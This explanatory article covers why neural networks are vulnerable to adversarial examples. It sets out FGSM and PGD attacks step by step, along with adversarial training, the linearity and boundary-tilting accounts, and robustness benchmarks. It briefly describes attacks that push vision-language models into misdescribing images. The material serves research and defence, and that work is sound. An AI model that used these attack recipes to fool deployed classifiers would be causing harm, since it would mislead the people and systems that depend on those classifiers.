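# Why Adversarial Examples Exist in Neural Networks, and What That Means for Saliency Maps

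## What are adversarial examples, and what must an explanation account for?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the same label. The standard examples are photographs. A neural network that recognises most of the pictures in a test set can label those same pictures "ostrich" after changes too faint for people to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Thousands of papers on attacks and defences have followed, but researchers still disagree about the cause. Their disagreement matters for security. It also matters for saliency maps, which are meant to show how much each pixel matters to a prediction, because many of them display the same gradient that attacks use.

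### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and networks usually take its pictures at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Write x for this list, with every entry scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier with weights θ turns x into one raw score per class, the logit z_c(x), and then turns the logits into probabilities:

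p(c | x) = exp(z_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the two largest logits are equal, so the prediction changes when x crosses it.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x), where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the network gives y a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Each training step computes how the loss varies with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Continuing the same calculation back to the image gives the input gradient ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each colour value, showing how fast the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the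 image.

Whether a change counts as slight depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed value of the chosen norm. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. If all 3,072 values in an image change by that much, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74, although each value has changed by only about 3% of its range.

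With these pieces the definition is short. For an image x with correct label y, the image x + δ is adversarial if

argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and if x + δ is still a valid image. Robust accuracy, in principle, is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. Nobody can search every point within the budget, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that survive. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out, the resulting figure is an upper bound, since a better attack may still turn up. The definition also contains no human being. A small norm stands in for "a person would not change the label", and the substitution works only while ε is small: an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

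### The discovery

Given an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make the network label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l) instead. They adjusted the constant c by line search until the network labelled x + r as l.

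The search succeeded on every image they tried. They ran it on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), on AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, and on a network with about a billion weights trained on YouTube frames. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. It averaged 0.0065 over 64 AlexNet examples, which is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. A digit classifier with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.64% fell to zero accuracy at an average distortion of 0.058.

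Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much instability the layers could produce. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors limits how much the whole network can stretch it. For AlexNet, they computed upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers, which multiply to nearly 800,000. That product is too large to rule out adversarial examples, but it doesn't prove that they exist. They acknowledged that it also doesn't explain why an example made for one network should fool another.

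### Training against the attack

An obvious remedy for a network that fails on adversarial examples is to train it on some. Szegedy and colleagues did this with a small digit classifier and reduced its error on ordinary test images to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. They saw this improvement only when they perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images, and their L-BFGS search for adversarial examples was too slow for large networks.

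Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most for the current weights. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average loss low even under these changes. If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation of an image, no attack within the budget can succeed on it.

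For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

where α is a small step size and Π clips any value that has strayed further than ε from the original image. A single step of full size ε, taken from the image itself, is the older fast gradient sign method. In their CIFAR-10 training each image got seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (on the 0–255 scale), after which the network updated its weights on the perturbed image as if it were ordinary data. Every update therefore costs several extra passes through the network, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) names this expense as the main obstacle to scaling the method up.

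PGD was not guaranteed to come close to the maximum loss within the perturbation budget. To check how close it came, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, with angles close to 90° between their perturbations, but the loss was nearly the same at every endpoint. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

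Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. The success of adversarial training depended heavily on network size. The smallest MNIST networks learned to classify digits well with ordinary training, but with adversarial training they predicted one fixed class for every image. Success also depended on the quality of the attack used during training. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained only against the fast gradient sign method overfitted to it and had no resistance to PGD.

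### Where robustness stands in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences. It scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score when somebody finds a stronger attack. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or on gradients that are zero everywhere, because these often just obstruct the attacker's search. The leading entries and some reference points are listed below.

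| Network | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry (WideResNet-94-16) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.52% | 0% |
| Best entry (Swin-L) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. A rival entry once ranked above it at 75.28%, until a stronger attack lowered that figure to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted that the newest network in the ranking in July 2026 still dated from 2024. The ranking may therefore miss later work that nobody submitted.

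On ImageNet, the best robust network appears to be more accurate than the standard one even on clean images, but the two differ greatly in size and design. Bunzel compared all 30 robust ImageNet networks in the ranking with published accuracies for the same architectures under ordinary training, and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points in clean accuracy. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks that had an exact match at the 8/255 budget, the average loss was 7.9 points. The loss varies a lot between networks, and one ImageNet entry was slightly more accurate than its standard counterpart.

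Networks that resist these attacks also don't necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made so that a given network would disagree with another, its choices matched people's about half the time, which is chance. The majority choice of other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. Because the pictures were selected to provoke disagreement, the result is little evidence about everyday error rates, but it shows that a network can be stable within a small perturbation budget and still have category boundaries quite unlike ours.

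Vision-language models, a newer kind of model that takes an image together with text and answers in words, have the same weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) includes an attack that makes such a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 on 100 ImageNet pictures, asking each model what the picture showed. Budgets of 0.002 to 0.005 in the ℓ∞ norm were enough to degrade all three models' answers. On a 0-to-1 scale, the larger figure is little more than one step in 255. These are small open models, and the attackers had full access to their weights, which makes the attack easier than attacking a commercial system from outside.

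### The first guess, and the facts it has to fit

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could classify new images so well but fail on images that look identical to them. They suggested that adversarial examples form a set of extremely low probability, so a test set practically never contains one, but that the set is also dense, "much like the rational numbers", so there is one close to virtually every image. They pictured "pockets" in the highly nonlinear function that a deep network computes, but said they did not know how common the pockets were.

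If adversarial inputs are rare, random noise should nearly always miss them, which is consistent with its weak effect. Adversarial distortions of 0.058 fooled a two-hidden-layer digit classifier every time, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same classifier. Noise ten times stronger left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

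Other facts fit the pocket explanation less well. Adversarial examples exist for almost every network trained in the ordinary way, as the zeros in the table suggest, and also for classifiers with no hidden layers, which lack the deep nonlinearity that could create pockets. In the 2013 experiments, one such linear classifier failed completely at an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as the deeper network's. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people had often seen the problem as a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers share it.

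An explanation must also account for how far adversarial regions extend. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing direction, every resulting example still fooled the network it was made for. The adversarial region therefore extends well past the point where the search first enters it, whereas a small pocket should soon end. Mądry and colleagues found many separate loss maxima around single images, which suggests that there are many such directions.

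Transfer between networks is even harder to reconcile with the idea of accidental pockets. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then made adversarial examples for one network and enlarged the perturbations. These examples caused error rates of 98% in a differently built network trained on the same half and 43% in a network trained on the other half, while random noise of the same size caused under 3%. Before the perturbations were enlarged, the rates were 26.2% and 5.9%, so transfer is far from automatic. Fooled networks also often agree on the wrong class, yet the perturbation, when magnified enough to see, usually looks to a person like noise, with nothing in it that resembles that class.

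Finally, an explanation has to account for adversarial training, which only partly works and has drawbacks. It raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 73.71%, so the images and the perturbation budget alone cannot explain such extreme fragility. It also changes which adversarial examples transfer between networks. Mądry and colleagues' robust network kept 86.0% accuracy on examples made for an ordinarily trained copy, but only 64.2% on examples made for a second robust copy. Even the best CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra data, loses 20 percentage points of accuracy to changes that most people would not notice.

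## How does the linearity account explain them, and how does the fast gradient sign method work?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are fragile because they are too linear. A year earlier, Szegedy's group had guessed that the cause was the high nonlinearity of deep networks. The linearity argument starts from a model with no hidden layers, and the math is little more than a sum.

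### Many small changes, one large sum

A linear classifier multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results, which gives the score w·x. If somebody adds a perturbation η to the image, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so it changes by w·η, whatever the image shows. Suppose that no entry of η may be larger than ε. Each term w_iη_i can then add at most ε times the absolute value of w_i, and it does so when η_i has size ε and the same sign as w_i. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and the rise is

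w·η = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, n is the number of weights and m is their mean absolute value. Subtracting the same pattern lowers the score by the same amount.

The effect of the perturbation can grow with the number of input values n, because each value adds a term to the sum, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. Digital photographs usually store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not change its answer when every entry of the perturbation is below that precision. A linear classifier may do so anyway. They call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent picture, because the model responds to the signal that lines up best with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

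A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. If the weights all have size m = 0.01 and the budget is the usual ε = 8/255, the worst-case perturbation shifts the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If every value still moves by 8/255 but a coin toss decides each sign, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is only εm√n, or about 0.017. The worst-case shift is larger by a factor of √n, about 55. If the score feeds a logistic model that gives the correct class a probability of 70%, the worst case lowers the probability to 47% and changes the prediction. A typical random perturbation of the same size changes the probability by less than half a percentage point.

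When the weights differ in size, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is somewhat below √n (about 0.8√n for weights that follow a bell curve). The argument also depends on the weights staying roughly the same size as images grow. With m still at 0.01, the worst-case shift for an ImageNet picture of 150,528 values would be about 47, but if the weights shrank in proportion to 1/n, the shift would not grow at all.

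Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result for the ℓ2 norm. For a linear classifier on d input values, a perturbation in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest one that changes the label. For an ImageNet picture, √d is nearly 400. They extended the proof to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly, then tested it on the small network LeNet and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. In these tests the attacker could search only a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions, where the predicted factor is √(d/m). In subspaces as small as 1% of the full space, the average factor was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. This explains, without assuming that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, how random noise can be nearly harmless to a classifier even when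 the decision boundary is very close to the image.

### From the linear score to the fast gradient sign method

Deep networks contain nonlinear units, but designers choose units that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. A rectified linear unit, the most common kind, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Networks built from either kind are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and every logit is an exactly linear function of the image within each region. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that even sigmoid networks need careful tuning to keep their units mostly on the nearly straight part of the S-shaped curve. They therefore expected that an attack designed for a linear model would also damage a deep one.

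To build that attack, replace the loss near the image by its linear approximation. Writing g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y),

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The gradient now has the role that the weights had before. By the same reasoning, the best perturbation with no entry larger than ε is

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the approximation predicts that it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. In practice an attacker does the following:

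1. Run the network on the image x and compute the loss for the correct label y.
2. Carry the gradient calculation back through the network to the image, which gives g.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of g, multiply by ε, and add the result to x.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Run the network on the new image to see whether the prediction has changed.

The clipping is a practical addition that Wong's course notes, *Adversarial* (2022), describe as typical. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss for that label and subtract its sign, which lowers that loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used this version to target the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

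FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, which makes it much faster than the L-BFGS search and still a common choice when speed matters. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) sped it up further in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They replaced the backward pass with a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the network's hidden-layer values, which increased throughput by 532% and preserved much of the attack's strength.

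The formula uses the sign of the gradient because the limit on the perturbation is set in the ℓ∞ norm. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the same linearised problem for a family of norms. The table gives three cases, with an example for an image of only two values, where g = (3, 4) is the gradient and ε = 0.1.

| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in loss | Example |
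|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | ε · sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, 0.1), rise 0.7 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean length) | ε · g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.06, 0.08), rise 0.5 |
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | all of ε on the value with the largest gradient entry | ε × that entry's size | (0, 0.1), rise 0.4 |

An ℓ∞ constraint limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker changes every pixel by the maximum amount, including those that barely affect the loss. An ℓ2 constraint limits the total length of the perturbation, so the attacker makes larger changes where the gradient is larger. The resulting ℓ2 perturbation is a rescaled version of the input gradient, the same vector that many saliency maps display.

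### Why it is exact for logistic regression

In a deep network FGSM is only as good as the linear approximation. In logistic regression it finds the worst perturbation exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model give the class +1 a probability that depends on the score w·x + b, where b is a constant. The loss is then

L = ζ(−y(w·x + b)),  with ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z))

The function ζ always increases, so the loss is largest when −y(w·x + b) is largest. Because that quantity is linear in x, the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most is −yε·sign(w). FGSM gives the same perturbation, because the gradient of the loss is a positive number times −yw. The loss curves as x moves, but this changes only the gradient's length, which FGSM discards when it takes the sign.

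Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the images perturbed with ε = 0.25. To attack a model like this, the attacker adds a single pattern, sign(w), to every image of one digit and subtracts it from every image of the other. When they displayed the pattern, it showed nothing a person would recognise as the difference between a 3 and a 7.

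### How well it works on other networks

The other experiments used a softmax classifier, which is the version of logistic regression for many classes, and networks of maxout units.

| Classifier | Images and ℓ∞ budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (preprocessed), ε = 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

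These budgets are larger than they may look. Moving every MNIST pixel by 0.25 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.25, about four times the distortion that Szegedy's slower search needed on the same digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the figure by arguing that MNIST pixels mostly mean "ink" or "no ink", and people read the perturbed digits without difficulty. Preprocessing left the CIFAR-10 pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation and isn't directly comparable to 8/255 on raw pixels.

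A much smaller step was enough on ImageNet. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the field's best-known example, a photograph that GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step of ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. That was one chosen image, but Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on many ImageNet pictures and measured error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 on the 0–255 scale. They also found that repeating small steps toward the least likely class fooled the network in more than 99% of cases, so a single linear step misses many adversarial examples.

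Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence for linearity was that such a crude attack succeeded. They also tested for linearity directly in one case, by moving an image of a 4 in both directions along the FGSM perturbation and plotting the ten logits of a maxout network. The curves were visibly piecewise linear. The predictions also stayed wrong over wide ranges of ε, which is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets.

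### Training on fast adversarial examples

Because FGSM is cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new adversarial examples at every step of training. They minimised an equal mixture of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its perturbed version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

With ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced the test error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in the original network, which had 240 units per layer. That network still made errors on adversarial versions of its own training images, so the researchers enlarged it to 1,600 units per layer and trained it for longer, which brought the average test error over five runs to 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%.

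Two control experiments repeated the training with random noise in place of FGSM. In one, each pixel moved up or down by ε at random, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. In the other, each pixel changed by a random amount between −ε and ε, and the error rate was 90.4%. The linear argument predicts this failure because random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any weight vector, so training on it rarely includes the inputs that cause errors.

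Logistic regression shows what the training does. Under the worst perturbation its loss becomes

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the penalty in L1 weight decay. But weight decay adds the penalty to the loss, where it keeps pushing the weights down no matter how well the model is doing. In adversarial training the term is inside ζ, so its influence fades once the model classifies an image with a wide margin. Because of this difference, maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer kept their training error above 5%.

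Adversarial training doesn't make a linear model robust, because the model's score changes at the same rate everywhere. A network with a hidden layer can in principle keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists adversarial examples, although training isn't guaranteed to find it.

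The figure of 17.9% measures resistance to one attack. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Kurakin and colleagues later tested for another weakness, which they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so a network trained on FGSM examples may learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They re-examined the 2014 digit network and found at most 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test images, too few to explain the improvement. Their own ImageNet experiment revealed a more serious weakness. After training on one-step attacks, a network kept 74.5% accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, but only 3.0% against an iterative attack with the same budget. If the loss were linear within the budget, the two attacks would have found equally harmful perturbations. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples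 and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues strongly discourage relying on FGSM for either attack or defence, because it works only where the gradient at the image predicts the network's behaviour nearby.

### Less linear models, ensembles and generative models

If linearity causes adversarial examples, a model that is far from linear should be less vulnerable to them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares an image with stored centres. Its confidence in a class is high near the matching centre and falls towards zero in every direction away from it, whereas a linear score keeps rising as long as the input moves in the right direction.

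On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a shallow RBF network an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 99.9% for the softmax classifier. The RBF network's average confidence was 1.2% on its mistakes and 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. The attack still succeeded on more than half of the images by the usual definition, which requires only a wrong label.

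Goodfellow and colleagues also fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on digits, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the samples, softmax regression on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. This fits the idea that linear models extrapolate confidently into regions where they have seen no data. But the RBF network generalises poorly, because it responds only near its centres. When they tried to build deeper networks with similar units, every version that resisted attack had a high error on its training data. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb".

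Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two other hypotheses. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging many networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random seed, had an error rate of 91.1% on examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples made against only one member. A single network's rate was 89.4%, so averaging gave almost no protection. The second was that a network that also learns what real digits look like would have low confidence in perturbed ones. A multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that does learn this, had an error rate of only 0.88% on clean digits, but FGSM raised it to 97.5%. As they acknowledged, this result from one model doesn't rule out that other kinds of generative training could help.

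### Why the same example fools different networks

The linear account offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, the fact that fitted the pocket explanation worst. An adversarial perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the loss gradient and enough length. Many directions meet that condition, so the perturbation doesn't have to reach a precise point. A perturbation made for one network will therefore often work on another whose gradient points roughly the same way.

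Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to explain why networks fooled by the same example tend to agree on the wrong class. They proposed that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different halves of a dataset because learning generalises. If two deep networks both resemble it, similar perturbations will push them towards similar mistakes.

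Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network makes fewer mistakes. When they counted only examples that both models got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network in 84.6% of cases and the RBF network in 54.3%. The hypothesis predicts the higher figure for the softmax classifier, which is linear. The RBF network's figure is harder to interpret, because it is far above the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that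 it too behaves in a strongly linear way. But some digits look alike, so any two reasonable classifiers might confuse the same pairs.

Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they magnified ℓ2 perturbations of digits tenfold. Part of a 2 disappeared and left a 7, a 3 gained strokes that made it an 8, and a 6 turned into a 5. They suggested that perturbations transfer because each is a small but meaningful step towards another class. However, their pictures came from one sigmoid network and ten digits, and the enlarged perturbations were still hard to interpret visually on their own.

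Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues later measured how many adversarial directions different networks share (*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2017). They used the fact that, when the loss is linearised, its gradient can be divided among k perpendicular directions so that a step along each raises the loss by 1/√k as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. For a fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations of ℓ2 length 5 that each fooled it, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the perturbations fooled the second network 89% of the time. The overlap between two convolutional networks was much smaller, with only 2 of about 15 directions shared.

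Tramèr and colleagues also made a perturbation without using any network. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, then moved each digit towards the other class along that direction by an ℓ2 distance of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. A direction computed only from the training data can therefore fool several kinds of model, as we would expect if they all resemble a linear classifier of that data.

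The same researchers then built a case in which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels in images of digits so that the two had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this difference, but a quadratic model can use it to classify perfectly because it multiplies pixels together. On unaltered digits, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. On the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one didn't fool the other. Transfer therefore depends on whether the models have learned to use the same patterns.

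*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks without assuming linearity. Two networks that compute the same function of the image must fail on the same perturbed images, even if they represent the image differently inside. But a perturbation of the first network's hidden layer may have no effect when applied to the second's, because the second's hidden values could be a rotated version of the first's. In an experiment with ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in random seed, perturbations of the image worked almost as well on networks outside the attacked group as on those in it, while perturbations of hidden layers mostly failed to transfer. The ℓ∞ budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0, far above the usual one. On this view, transfer shows that networks trained on similar data learn similar functions,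 and resemblance to a common linear classifier is only one way that could happen.

Goodfellow and colleagues conceded in 2014 that their hypothesis did not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes or all those that carry over between models. They claimed only that a significant proportion were consistent with linear behaviour being a major cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later challenged the premise itself, reporting that networks are significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

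## Does the linearity account hold for deep networks?

The linearity account argues that many small input changes can add up to a large change in output, and claims that deep networks are linear enough for this to happen. Critics have attacked both parts. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objected that the first part considers how the perturbation's effect grows with input dimension but ignores that the original input's effect grows too. Against the second part, later measurements showed that adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, also makes their loss closer to linear around the data.

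### The score can grow as well

A perturbation to an image with n values can shift a linear score by εmn, which grows with n. But the score w·x is also a sum of n terms. Tanay and Griffin point out that if extra pixels leave the typical weights and pixel values unchanged, the score can also grow in proportion to n, in which case the perturbation changes it by the same fraction as before.

One experiment used handwritten 3s and 7s to test whether images with more pixels are easier to attack. The images were enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, and a little noise was added to both versions. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave a wide gap between the classes, was then trained on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and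 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The large images were therefore no easier to attack, despite having 51 times as many pixels.

This experiment favours the objection, because interpolated pixels contain no new information. Whether the score grows as fast as the perturbation's effect depends on how the weights align with the image. If the weights match a pattern that covers the whole image, each extra pixel tends to add to the score, which grows like n. If they have no particular relation to the image, most of the terms cancel and the score grows only like √n, more slowly than the perturbation's effect. Tanay and Griffin showed that high dimension alone isn't enough to make a linear classifier fragile, but it may still contribute.

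Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no close adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted all the pixels on the right about equally. If those weights are 1, changing every pixel by 8/255 moves the score by about 157, but the boundary is 2,500 away. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary turns the right half grey, and a person would also hesitate to classify that image. They admit that the problem is very artificial, but it still shows that linearity in 10,000 dimensions doesn't guarantee adversarial examples.

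Tanay and Griffin also doubted the evidence from logistic regression. The perturbations that fool it on digits are easy to see and, in their view, have a clear meaning, since they look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet are faint and look like noise, so the two kinds of classifier may fail for different reasons.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

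Tanay and Griffin base their alternative explanation on the fact that natural images fill only a small part of input space. A classifier only has to separate the classes within that region. Outside it, the classifier's boundary can run in any direction and may pass very close to the images.

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first value of each input is +1 in class A and −1 in class B, while the second is unrelated to the class and stays within 0.01 of zero. The sensible boundary is the line x₁ = 0, which is a distance of 1 from every input. Suppose a classifier instead uses the score x₁ + 10x₂. Its scores lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for class A and between −1.1 and −0.9 for class B, so it makes no errors. But adding (−0.01, −0.1) to the input (1, 0) changes the score from 1 to −0.01, which changes the prediction from A to B. Ordinary test data can't reveal this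 weakness because the second value hardly varies in them.

Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between those averages, its distance from each is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so rotating the weights from 9° to 81° brings the boundary 6.3 times closer. They also calculated how many predictions such a rotation changes when the data follow a normal distribution. If the variance is 1 along the original direction and one millionth along the direction of the tilt, the same rotation changes only 0.2% of the labels, so a classifier can become much more fragile with almost no change in accuracy.

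They blamed the tilt on overfitting. In one test they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. An SVM with regularisation, which discourages it from fitting every training image, tilted by about 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all the noise images and tilted by about 87°. Although this SVM was linear, the perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation a millionfold increased the angle from 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate setting.

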